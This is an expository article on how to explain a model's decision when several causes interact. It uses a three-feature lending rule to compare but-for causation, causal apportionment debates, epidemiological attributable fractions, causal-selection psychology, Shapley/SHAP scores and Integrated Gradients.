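# Explaining a model's decision when many causes acted together

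## What it means to explain a decision that had several causes

Explaining a model's decision means working out which parts of its input the decision depended on, and how. The models range from short lists of rules that a bank wrote by hand to neural networks with billions of internal parameters, and the decision may be a credit score, a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer. Research on this problem is called explainable AI. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trace its start as a formal research programme to 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began to fund methods for explaining opaque models after the fact. They say the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted the same year, made explaining automated decisions a matter of legal compliance.

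A model's decision usually depends on many inputs at once, and those inputs interact. A large debt may make no difference for an applicant with a high salary but lead to a refusal for one with a low salary. The question "Which factor caused the refusal?" may then have several defensible answers, or none, and people who disagree about the answer are sometimes answering different questions. A lender's rule with only three inputs can produce most of these difficulties, but discussing it requires a few definitions first.

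### Features, baselines, interventions and causes

A model can be treated as a function that takes a list of inputs and returns an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as f(x), where x = (x₁, …, x_d) lists the inputs and the output is a single number. They allow any method of computing f, such as a set of decision trees or a deep network. Each input is called a feature, such as income in a credit model or one word of the prompt in a language model.

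An explanation also needs a baseline, written x′, to compare the decision with, and it has to account for the difference f(x) − f(x′). Sarpong and Commey list several common choices, including an input of all zeros, the population average, and inputs the analyst samples from the training data. With sampled inputs, the baseline is a distribution, and the average of f over it replaces f(x′).

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream of it respond. It is usually written do(X = x), and it differs from observing that X has the value x. Applicants who get calls from debt collectors have more past defaults than other applicants, but blocking the calls would not remove the defaults. One can also intervene on a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats a computational model, such as a small binary circuit, as a causal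 model, so an analyst can set one of its variables and see what the rest of the circuit produces.

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, so their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

A but-for cause is a factor without which, all else equal, the outcome would have been different. Lawyers rely heavily on the but-for test. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 ruling on employment discrimination, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The Court added that an event often has more than one but-for cause. For example, if a car crash happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, each driver's mistake is a but-for cause of the crash.

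### The lending rule

A lender refuses credit if the applicant's income is low and their debt is high, or if the applicant had a recent default. Write L = 1 for low income, D = 1 for high debt, R = 1 for a recent default, and f = 1 for a refusal. Then

f = (L AND D) OR R.

The lender refuses five of the eight possible applicants. Ana has low income and high debt but no default, so her features are (1, 1, 0). Ben has all three problems, so his features are (1, 1, 1). The lender refuses both.

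| What changes | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | refused | refused |
| Income becomes adequate | approved | refused |
| Debt becomes low | approved | refused |
| Default disappears | has none | refused |
| Income and debt both improve | approved | refused |
| Income improves and default disappears | has none | approved |
| Debt improves and default disappears | has none | approved |

Ana's low income and high debt are joint causes. Raising her income or lowering her debt would be enough to reverse her refusal, so each is a but-for cause. For an applicant with none of the three problems, adding low income alone changes f by 0, adding high debt alone changes it by 0, and adding both changes it by 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the separate effects, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so it accounts for the entire joint effect.

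Even for Ana, the baseline makes a difference. Compared with an applicant who has no problems, she differs in two features. Compared with another low-income applicant whose debt is small, she differs only in debt, which then accounts for the whole refusal. If the lender compares her with the average over all eight profiles, weighted equally, the baseline value is 5/8 and only 3/8 remains to explain. None of these comparisons is wrong, but each explains the refusal relative to a different baseline.

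No single change would reverse Ben's refusal. With an adequate income, he would still be refused because of the default, and without the default, he would still be refused because of his low income and high debt. By the but-for test, none of these three features caused the refusal, although he has more against him than Ana has. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each is enough for the outcome, so removing any one changes nothing. Ben's default is one sufficient cause, and the combination of his low income and high debt is the other. These two causes also interact, but in the opposite direction from Ana's. Each alone would change f by 1, and both together also change it by 1, so the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

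One repair is to run the but-for test on sets of features. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, consider a version in which a set counts as a cause if changing all of its members would change the outcome but changing any smaller subset would not. Ben's refusal has two such sets, {default, income} and {default, debt}. The default belongs to both, which seems right. But the test doesn't settle how responsible any one member is. One could say that no single feature was responsible, or that all the members of a set were equally responsible. Urbaniak and colleagues find both answers unsatisfying, the second because it assigns equal responsibility regardless of what happened in the particular case.

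Philosophers disagree about such cases too. The best-known theory of causation built on the but-for idea is David Lewis's, from 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought that cases where two processes both run all the way to the effect are poor tests of such a theory, because people have no clear judgements about them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) sides with the accounts that count each overdetermining event as a cause. On that view, Ben's default caused his refusal, as did his income and debt, and the but-for test is too strict.

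### Two programs for the same rule

So far the rule is only a table of inputs and outputs. A lender has to run it as a program, and there is more than one way to write it. The parallel program runs both tests on everybody:

```
pair_test    = low_income AND high_debt
default_test = recent_default
refuse       = pair_test OR default_test
```

The sequential program looks for a default first, and reads income and debt only if there was none:

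```
if recent_default:
    refuse
else if low_income AND high_debt:
    refuse
else:
    approve
```

Both programs give the same decision for each of the eight applicants. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses mergesort and quicksort, which both put a list in order, as an example of two different algorithms that compute the same function.

Both programs refuse Ana in much the same way, because of her income and debt, but they refuse Ben in different ways. In the parallel program he fails both tests, so his refusal is overdetermined. The sequential program stops at the default and never reads his income or debt. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and keeps a backup cause from acting. In Lewis's standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other sees the trigger pulled and holds back. The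 dictator would have died without the first assassin, so her shot fails the but-for test, yet hardly anyone would say that the second assassin killed him.

The two programs return the same decision for every application, so submitting altered versions of Ben's application cannot reveal which one the lender runs. Any explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs must therefore explain Ben's refusal identically under both. Sarpong and Commey list this property, implementation invariance, among the axioms researchers use to compare methods. Under this axiom, models that compute the same function should receive the same explanation.

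Whether that is a merit depends on what one wants to know. Someone who wants to know how the lender treats applicants in general needs only the function, and the order of the tests may be an arbitrary coding choice. Many programming languages skip the right half of an OR when the left half is true, so a programmer who put the income-and-debt test on the left would have made Ben's income and debt preempt his default, perhaps without noticing.

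Urbaniak and colleagues give an example that supports the opposite conclusion. Their imaginary Old Boys' Club Bank checks an applicant's credit only if the applicant is a man, and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, so neither factor passes the but-for test. But the bank never checked her credit, and Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that her gender alone caused the rejection. A bank that checked everyone's credit and then rejected all women regardless would have lent to the same people, but it would at least have considered Alice's bad credit.

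The law often agrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* says that in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, people whose acts were each necessary for a harm are commonly all liable for it in full. When two culpable people each did enough to cause the harm alone, both are liable, even though neither act was necessary. When one sufficient act preempted another, only the person behind the preempting act is liable. The difference between these last two cases also affects the letter that Ben receives. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on credit notices, the reasons for a refusal must describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored. A lender with the sequential program never considered Ben's income, so its letter could not give income as a reason.

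### Three questions about one refusal

All of this concerns what the model responded to. People use similar words to ask what caused the outcome in the world or what the person could change, but the answers to these three questions can be completely different.

Suppose Ben's income fell last year, he borrowed to cover his rent, and he then missed payments on the loan. If his income had not fallen, he would have had neither the debt nor the default, and the lender would have approved him. The fall in income was therefore a but-for cause of the refusal in the world, but not inside the model, because changing the income entry on Ben's application leaves the debt and default entries unchanged. Telling Ben to find a better-paid job and reapply next week would also be bad advice, because a raise now would not erase his default.

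Most of the literature on explainable AI deals with the model. Afroogh and colleagues observe that "explanation" in that field generally refers to how a model works and not to how the world works. Someone who studies lending, though, may care more about why borrowers fail to repay than about why a model predicted that they would. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define a quantity for this purpose, the feature intervention effect:

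Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)].

Here Y is the real outcome, E is the average, and +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the feature's mean. The number is the average change in Y if someone moved feature i from the low value to the high one. A feature's effect on Y can be larger or smaller than its usefulness for prediction suggests. If X₁ affects Y only through X₂, X₁ adds little to a model that already has X₂, although changing X₁ would change Y. A feature that is a consequence of Y, like the calls from debt collectors, may predict Y very well but have no effect on it.

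A further question is what the person could change. The literature discusses this as recourse, the actions a person could take to obtain a better decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses the criticism that a statement of what would have to be different does not tell a person how to act. Such statements often ignore how features affect one another, as income affects savings, so they may call for changes that nobody could make. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) likewise distinguishes knowing what one needs to achieve from knowing how to achieve it.

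*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) reports experiments on credit models in which, among one group of refused applicants, 41.0% could reverse the decision by changing a single feature, 36.8% had to change two or more at once, and 22.2% could do nothing to change it. Ana resembles the 41.0%, provided she can pay down her debt. Ben has to wait until his default no longer counts as recent and must also raise his income or reduce his debt in the meantime, so whether he has recourse depends on how long he can wait.

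### The main families of methods

Single-feature scores give each feature a number for its part in the decision. The best known, the Shapley value, is the feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of adding the features. Interaction scores give a number to a group of features jointly rather than to any one member. Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Sufficient reasons, which are closely related, are smallest sets of feature values that fix the decision whatever the other features are. Theories of actual causation are used to identify what brought about the outcome in a particular case. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) informally describes them as extending the but-for test to cover preemption and overdetermination. Researchers can also intervene on a network's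 internal parts, treating the network itself as a causal graph. In activation patching, they replace one component's activity with its activity on another input and measure how the output changes. Mueller (2024) describes this procedure step by step in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

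## Can a joint effect be divided among its causes?

Ana's low income and high debt together led to her refusal. If we ask how much of the refusal was due to each, it is hard to say what would make half and half the right answer and 70 to 30 the wrong one. Geneticists face the same problem when asked how much of a man's height comes from his genes and how much from his environment. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that such questions have no answer when the causes interact.

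### Bricks, mortar and forces

The argument runs as follows.

1. To divide one outcome among its causes, one needs an amount of the outcome that each cause produced by itself.
2. Independent causes have such amounts. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, one can count the bricks that each man laid.
3. Interacting causes do not. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.
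4. So when causes interact, there is no fact about how much of the outcome was due to each.

In some cases in physics, a joint effect can be divided among its causes. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1994, first published in 1988), Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One can calculate the acceleration that each force would produce alone, and the actual acceleration is the sum of the two. Suppose gravity alone would produce 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone would produce 2 in the same direction. Together they produce 5, and removing gravity would reduce the acceleration by 3. Sober points out that the questions of what gravity contributed and what difference it made therefore have the same answer here.

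When two causes interact, adding one by itself changes the outcome by a different amount than removing it from the pair. Ana's low income would have had no effect by itself, but she would not have been refused without it. Ben's default was enough by itself to get him refused, but he would have been refused even if he hadn't defaulted.

Many scientists try to avoid the problem by using the analysis of variance. They ask what share of the variation in height across a population goes with differences in genes, and what share with differences in environment, rather than what produced one person's height. Lewontin objects that this answers a different question, because the shares depend on who is in the population. The lending rule shows how much the choice of population can matter. Among applicants with no recent default, the lender refuses those with both low income and high debt. Suppose that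 half of all applicants with no recent default have low income, and that income and debt vary independently in this group.

| Applicants with high debt | Variance due to income | Variance due to debt | Variance due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% |

The lender applies the same rule in both rows, but income looks like the dominant cause in one and almost irrelevant in the other. Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In the bottom row, the variance of the decision is 0.0475. If every applicant had high debt, debt would not vary, but the variance of the decision would rise to 0.25 because income alone would determine every decision.

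Lewontin allows one exception, when the causes add. Each then has the same effect regardless of the other, so the analysis does reveal how they work. But he thinks researchers assume additivity far too easily, often because they found little interaction within a narrow range of environments. He cites data on fruit fly larvae from different genetic lines, raised at three temperatures. A few lines survived poorly at every temperature, but most did well at some and badly at others, and their rankings changed with temperature.

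### Measuring a cause against a contrast

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks this conclusion is too pessimistic. Sober had suggested that causes can be compared only if they are "commensurable in the way they produce their effects", as two forces are. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, gives a counterexample in each direction. If a chemical reaction needs more energy than either of two lightning bolts can supply, but the two strike together and set it off, neither bolt deserves more credit, even though they are the same kind of thing and one is bigger. If a man calls his small dog just as a huge gust of wind blows it towards him, one can sensibly ask which moved the dog further, even though a call and a gust have no common unit. Northcott's criterion is whether at least one of the causes could have produced some of the effect without the other.

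Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W).

Here C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the comparison level, and W is everything else, held fixed. In Northcott's made-up example, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. With average fertilizer it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertilizer has a strength of 30. A normal breed with the expensive fertilizer would have reached 80, so the modified breed has a strength of 5. Many biologists think it is impossible to make such statements about a single plant.

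The drawback is that a cause's strength depends on what it is compared with. Compared with cheap fertilizer, which would have given 25 units, the expensive kind has a strength of 60. Compared with having no genes or no environment at all, genes and environment each have a strength of 85, since the plant needs both to exist. Northcott concedes that the orthodox view is right about this last comparison and that neither cause can be stronger than the other.

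Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, rejects the idea that the strengths of causes should sum to their joint effect. He imagines a society in which Black people earn 2 units without college and 3 with it, while white people earn 3 without and 7 with it. For a white graduate, college and being white each have a strength of 4, because removing either one lowers earnings from 7 to 3. The strengths sum to 8, although this person earns only 7. Northcott says it is a mistake to think of causal credit as a pie of fixed size. At Waterloo, if neither the British nor the Prussians could have beaten Napoleon alone, each army has a strength of 1 for a victory of size 1, even if one had ten times as many soldiers.

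This answers well how much difference a cause made, but it does not refute Lewontin's point about division. When the contrast is the absence of a problem, Northcott's formula expresses the but-for test as a number. Ana's income and debt therefore each score 1 for a single refusal, and Ben's three problems each score 0.

### Why shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists faced the same arithmetic problem when they tried to count how many cases of a disease each exposure caused. Many use a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976. As *Educational note* explains, a sufficient cause in this model is a combination of component causes that together produce the disease. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, and one component may belong to more than one of them. For a younger woman, the combination that leads to a heart attack may include smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older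 man may have a heart attack without either.

Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie and its components as slices. The lending rule has two pies, one made of low income and high debt, and one made of a recent default alone. Ana completes one and Ben completes both. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call sufficient causes redundant when a person completes more than one, as Ben does. They warn that studies underestimate the effect of an exposure when such people are common, and that a true cause may even appear to have no effect.

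In this model, a component's strength also varies between populations, because it depends on how common the other components of its pie are (Rothman and Greenland, 2005, *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*). Among applicants with no default, low income raises the refusal rate by 90 percentage points if 90% of them have high debt, but by only 10 points if 10% do.

Every slice of a causal pie is necessary for that pie to produce the effect, so the whole effect can be attributed to each slice. *The causal pie model* uses Rothman's example of a lamp that needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. If any one of these is missing, there is no light, so each is 100% responsible and the responsibilities add up to 500%.

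In real diseases, some cases needed both exposures and others needed only one. Pearce and Greenland (2023) illustrate this with asbestos and smoking in *On causal and preventive interdependence*. The risk of lung cancer is 1 per 1,000 with neither exposure, 5 with asbestos alone, 10 with smoking alone and 35 with both. They assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease and that nobody is susceptible to each exposure separately, though some people may be susceptible to asbestos alone and others to smoking alone. The 35 cases among 1,000 people with both exposures then divide as follows.

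| What the case required | Cases | Prevented by removing asbestos | Prevented by removing smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Asbestos only | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Smoking only | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Both | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 35 | 25 (71%) | 30 (86%) |

The two percentages sum to 157%. (Pearce and Greenland mistakenly print 61% for 25 out of 35.) Removing both exposures would prevent 34 cases, or 97%. The sum is higher because it counts the 21 joint cases twice, since removing either exposure would prevent them. Each percentage correctly gives the share of cases that removing one exposure would prevent, and someone deciding whether to ban asbestos needs the 71%. The percentages are misleading only when read as parts of a single total.

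Published statistics have the same feature. In figures from the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study, the shares of oesophageal cancer deaths attributed to smoking, alcohol, high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco sum to 115.8%, which leaves no room for any other cause. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* reallocates these deaths without dividing joint effects among the five factors. It attributes 41.9% of the deaths to the factors acting separately, about 33% to their combinations and 25.4% to other causes.

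Group averages can also hide interaction completely. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who gets the disease from either exposure alone and one who gets it only from both together. Each exposure alone gives the pair a risk of 50%, and both together give 100%, so the effects appear to add. The same risks would arise if one person were sensitive only to the first exposure and the other only to the second. Effects that add on average therefore do not show that the causes act independently in the individual case, as Lewontin's exception requires.

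### Making the shares sum to 100%

Courts and insurers sometimes need a division anyway. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) consider a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. They sort such workers into types by whether they would have developed cancer under each combination of exposures, then choose a rule for sharing responsibility within each type. Their main rule assigns all responsibility to an exposure that acted alone. It splits responsibility equally if both exposures were needed to cause the cancer or if either would have been enough. If the worker would have developed cancer without either exposure, the rule assigns all responsibility to background causes.

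Nobody can observe a worker's type, so Luo and colleagues average over the types that fit the known risks. Write r₀₀ for the risk with neither exposure, r₁₀ for smoking alone, r₀₁ for asbestos alone and r₁₁ for both. The shares are

smoking = (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁

asbestos = (r₁₁ + r₀₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁

background = r₀₀ / r₁₁.

With Pearce and Greenland's risks, smoking gets 55.7%, asbestos 41.4% and background causes 2.9%. For two factors, the Shapley value divides the excess risk in the same way. With risks from a Norwegian study, Luo and colleagues obtain 51.8%, 45.6% and 2.7%.

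The formula works even when the types are unknown, because the number of people for whom either exposure was enough cancels out. In the example above, that number could be anywhere from zero to four of the 35 cases. If it is zero, smoking's share is its 9 separate cases plus half of the 21 joint ones, or 19.5. If it is four, only 5 cases are due to smoking alone, while 25 needed both exposures and 4 needed either one. Smoking's share is then 5 plus half of 29, which is again 19.5.

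The calculation assumes that the exposures do not affect each other, that neither exposure protects anyone, and that people with different exposures are otherwise comparable, so that differences in risk reflect the exposures. These are factual assumptions, so evidence could count against them. The equal split is a choice, which Luo and colleagues make because it treats the two exposures symmetrically. They say that the right rule depends on the legal or practical setting.

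Other rules give different results from the same Norwegian data. A rule that assigns more responsibility to the worker's own vulnerability gives smoking 32.6%, asbestos 30.1% and background causes 37.4%. A rule that is harsher on employers gives asbestos between 56.2% and 57.4%, while one that is harsher on smokers gives smoking between 61.2% and 62.4%. These last two rules produce ranges because the unknown number of people in each type no longer cancels out. More data on cancer rates would not settle which exposure was mainly responsible, because choosing between these two rules is a judgment about fairness.

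When a lending model's rule is public, there are no hidden types to estimate. Ana's refusal required both problems, and the 50% share assigned to each comes entirely from the equal-split rule.

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, proposes to report the range of defensible answers instead of choosing one. Weitze sets out four conditions for dividing the joint effect of two causes that occur one after the other:

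- If one adds or rescales outcomes, the credit adds or scales with them.
- A cause that had no effect gets no credit.
- A cause whose effects are all helpful, and at least as helpful when the other cause is present, gets no blame.
- Credit treats starting a chain of events and blocking one consistently.

Weitze proves that a division meets these conditions exactly when it gives each cause its own separate effect plus some share, from none to all, of what the causes did together. The conditions rule out some popular methods, such as crediting every sale to the last advert the customer saw, but they don't determine which of the remaining methods to use.

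On the lung cancer figures, smoking's share could be anything from 9 to 30 of the 35 cases (26% to 86%), and asbestos's share anything from 11% to 71%. The share of Ana's refusal credited to her low income could be anything from none to all, because neither of her two problems had an effect on its own. Narrowing these ranges would require a further judgement about how much of the joint effect to credit to each cause. Weitze also advises people making a decision to compare their options directly, without dividing credit first.

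### Choosing one cause to name

Most people who ask why something happened want to hear about one cause, or a few, rather than percentages. US lenders also have to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. Psychologists call the choice of which causes to name causal selection. A fire may need both a gas leak and oxygen, but people name the leak. Northcott explains this as a comparison with normal cases, in which there is oxygen but no leak.

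Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that "normal" here covers what ought to happen as well as what usually happens. They discuss an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them and professors may not, although both groups usually do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants mostly agreed that the professor caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant did. Both had taken a pen, as both groups usually do, so they differed only in whether the rule allowed it.

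To test whether participants were just expressing blame, Hitchcock and Knobe used a story about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery together. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it. When both did, participants rated the red wire as more of a cause, although nobody holds a wire morally responsible. In another story, a doctor approves a drug against hospital policy, a pharmacist approves it properly, and the patient recovers. Both approvals were necessary, but participants gave the doctor's decision more of the credit. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and that they more readily imagine an abnormal event going normally than a normal event going wrong.

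In all these stories the outcome needed both factors. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, also tested cases in which either factor was enough. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector. The experimenters varied whether Billy's boss had told him to stay away, and whether the detector needed two people or only one. If Billy had broken the instruction, participants saw him as more of a cause when the detector needed two people, but less of a cause when one was enough.

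To explain the reversal, Icard and colleagues suppose that people imagine a factor as absent or present in proportion to how normal each possibility seems. When they imagine it absent, they check whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine it present, they check whether it would be enough for the outcome if the other factor varied as it normally does. The strength of a factor C is then

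P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency.

Suppose the abnormal factor has a probability of 0.1 and the normal one 0.9. The formula gives these values, which illustrate the theory and are not participants' ratings:

| | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal factor | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Normal factor | 0.19 | 0.90 |

When the outcome requires both factors, people mostly imagine the abnormal one as absent, and the outcome then doesn't occur. When either factor is enough, imagining the abnormal one as absent gives people no reason to credit it, because the other factor still produces the outcome. They can credit it only when they imagine it as present, which they seldom do.

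Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose a different calculation, in which people imagine many possible versions of the event, favouring those that are likely and close to what actually happened, and pick the factor whose presence correlates best with the outcome across them. With the same two probabilities, and ignoring closeness, the correlation is 0.94 for the abnormal factor and 0.10 for the normal one when both are needed. The two numbers swap when either is enough. Quillien and Lucas found, in reanalysed earlier data and new experiments, that their theory explained people's judgements better than its rivals.

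These participants judged short stories, and people may reason differently about a credit decision that affects them. But if the pattern carries over, the cause people name for Ana's refusal will depend on the other applicants. They will name her debt at a lender where low income is common and high debt is rare, and her income at a lender with the same rule but many well-paid applicants in debt.

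## Feature attribution with Shapley values

A lender that doesn't want to single out one cause can instead give every feature a score, an approach called feature attribution. The best-known method is SHAP, which Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, describe as by far the most widely used explanation method in science. Its arithmetic comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how partners in a joint venture could share their earnings. Luo and colleagues chose an equal split for their two causes of cancer, whereas Shapley wrote down general rules for sharing and proved that only one division satisfies them all.

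### The formula and its axioms

Shapley considered a game in which players can form any coalition S, and v(S) is what that coalition earns. Suppose the players join one at a time. A player's marginal contribution is the amount by which the total changes when that player joins, and it may depend on who has joined already. The Shapley value of player i is the average of i's marginal contributions over all possible orders:

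φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, where d is the number of players and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties, which *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) lists as follows:

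- **Efficiency.** The scores sum to the total, v(everyone) − v(nobody).
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything scores 0.
- **Linearity.** If the payoffs of one game are the sum of the payoffs of two others, each player's score is the sum of their scores in those two.

The first three axioms are enough to settle Ana's case. The shares must add up to the whole refusal, her clean record contributes nothing and gets no share, and her income and debt play identical roles, so each gets half. A 70 to 30 split between income and debt would violate symmetry.

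### How SHAP turns a prediction into a game

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. This is the average output when no features are known and the actual prediction f(x) when all of them are, so the scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the average.

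Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something has to fill the gaps. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, the average output among cases that share the known values. The most common SHAP software instead fills the gaps with values from background data, whatever the known features are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

Here x_S holds the applicant's values for the features in S, and X_rest is a random draw of values for the other features. The two definitions give the same scores when the features are independent, but the scores can differ when features are correlated.

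Lundberg and Lee also gave their own uniqueness theorem, under which SHAP is the only additive method with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, absent features score 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) corrects their formulation and proof, and derives uniqueness from a slightly different set of conditions that includes a form of symmetry. These theorems determine how to divide the earnings once the game is defined, but not which baseline to use or how to fill in missing features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that this choice substantially affects the scores.

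Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation. A model with 30 features has more than a billion coalitions, and in general the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the tree's structure to calculate one version of the scores quickly and exactly. For other models, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on a sample of coalitions.

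### Ana's and Ben's scores

We start with a baseline applicant who has none of the three problems, and add Ben's problems one at a time. In each of the six possible orders, one problem turns the approval into a refusal and gets all the credit for that order.

| Order in which the problems are added | Problem that triggers the refusal |
|---|---|
| Income, debt, default | Debt |
| Income, default, debt | Default |
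| Debt, income, default | Income |
| Debt, default, income | Default |
| Default, income, debt | Default |
| Default, debt, income | Default |

Ben's default triggers the refusal in four of the six orders, so it scores 2/3. His income and debt score 1/6 each. Ana has no default, so whichever of her two problems comes second triggers the refusal, and each scores 1/2.

If the baseline is the average over all eight profiles instead, only 3/8 remains to be shared, and the scores change.

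| | Income | Debt | Default | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, against an applicant with no problems | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, against an applicant with no problems | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ana, against the average | 7/24 | 7/24 | −5/24 | 3/8 |
| Ben, against the average | 2/24 | 2/24 | 5/24 | 3/8 |

Ana's clean record now has a negative score, because it made a refusal less likely than it is for the average applicant.

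These scores are a reasonable way to divide responsibility for a refusal, but a poor guide to what would have changed it. Ana's two scores of 1/2 don't show that her problems lead to refusal only in combination. She would get the same scores at a lender that refuses anyone with even one problem, where improving her income alone would achieve nothing. Ben's scores have the same defect. They would be identical at a lender that refuses only applicants with a recent default and at least one other problem, but that lender would approve him if he had no default.

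| Rule for refusal | Applicant | Scores for income, debt, default | Single change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (L AND D) OR R | Ana | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Income improves | approved |
| L OR D OR R | Ana | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Income improves | refused |
| (L AND D) OR R | Ben | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | Default disappears | refused |
| (L OR D) AND R | Ben | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | Default disappears | approved |

Comparing scores across applicants is no more reliable. At the original lender, Ben's default has a higher score than Ana's income, but removing the default would not change Ben's outcome, while a better income would get Ana approved.

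The formula shows why. Ben's default adds 1 when he has neither low income nor high debt, 1 when he has only one of them, and 0 when he has both. Only the last case describes Ben as he is, and it amounts to the but-for test. The Shapley value gives it a weight of 1/3 and gives the rest to hypothetical applicants with fewer problems. Calculating the scores exactly requires running the rule on all eight combinations of Ben's problems. Those eight results are enough to answer any question about what would have changed his decision, but SHAP reduces them to three scores.

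Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give an example with numerical features:

f = x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃.

The features are independent, each has an average of 0, and the input to explain is (1, 1, 1), where f = 3. Adding x₁ always raises the expected output by 1, so x₁ scores 1. Adding x₂ doesn't change the expected output if x₃ is still unknown, because x₃ is 0 on average, but raises it by 2 if x₃ is already known. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so x₂ scores 1, and by symmetry so does x₃. All three features have the same score, but setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 2, while setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 1.

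Sivill and Flach accept that the equal scores make sense as a way to divide the change in the prediction, but they argue that the scores misrepresent how the model behaves. They propose giving x₂ and x₃ a single joint score of 2.

### Integrated Gradients

For neural networks, a common alternative is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. At each point it measures how fast the output changes with feature i, and it then averages these rates and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

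IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

For well-behaved functions, these scores also sum to f(x) − f(x′).

The lending rule accepts only zeros and ones, so it has no gradients. But the polynomial LD + R − LDR matches it for all eight applicants and is smooth between those points. On the line from an applicant with no problems to Ben, all three inputs equal α, which goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 − α² for the default and α − α² for income and for debt. Their averages along the line are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as Ben's Shapley values.

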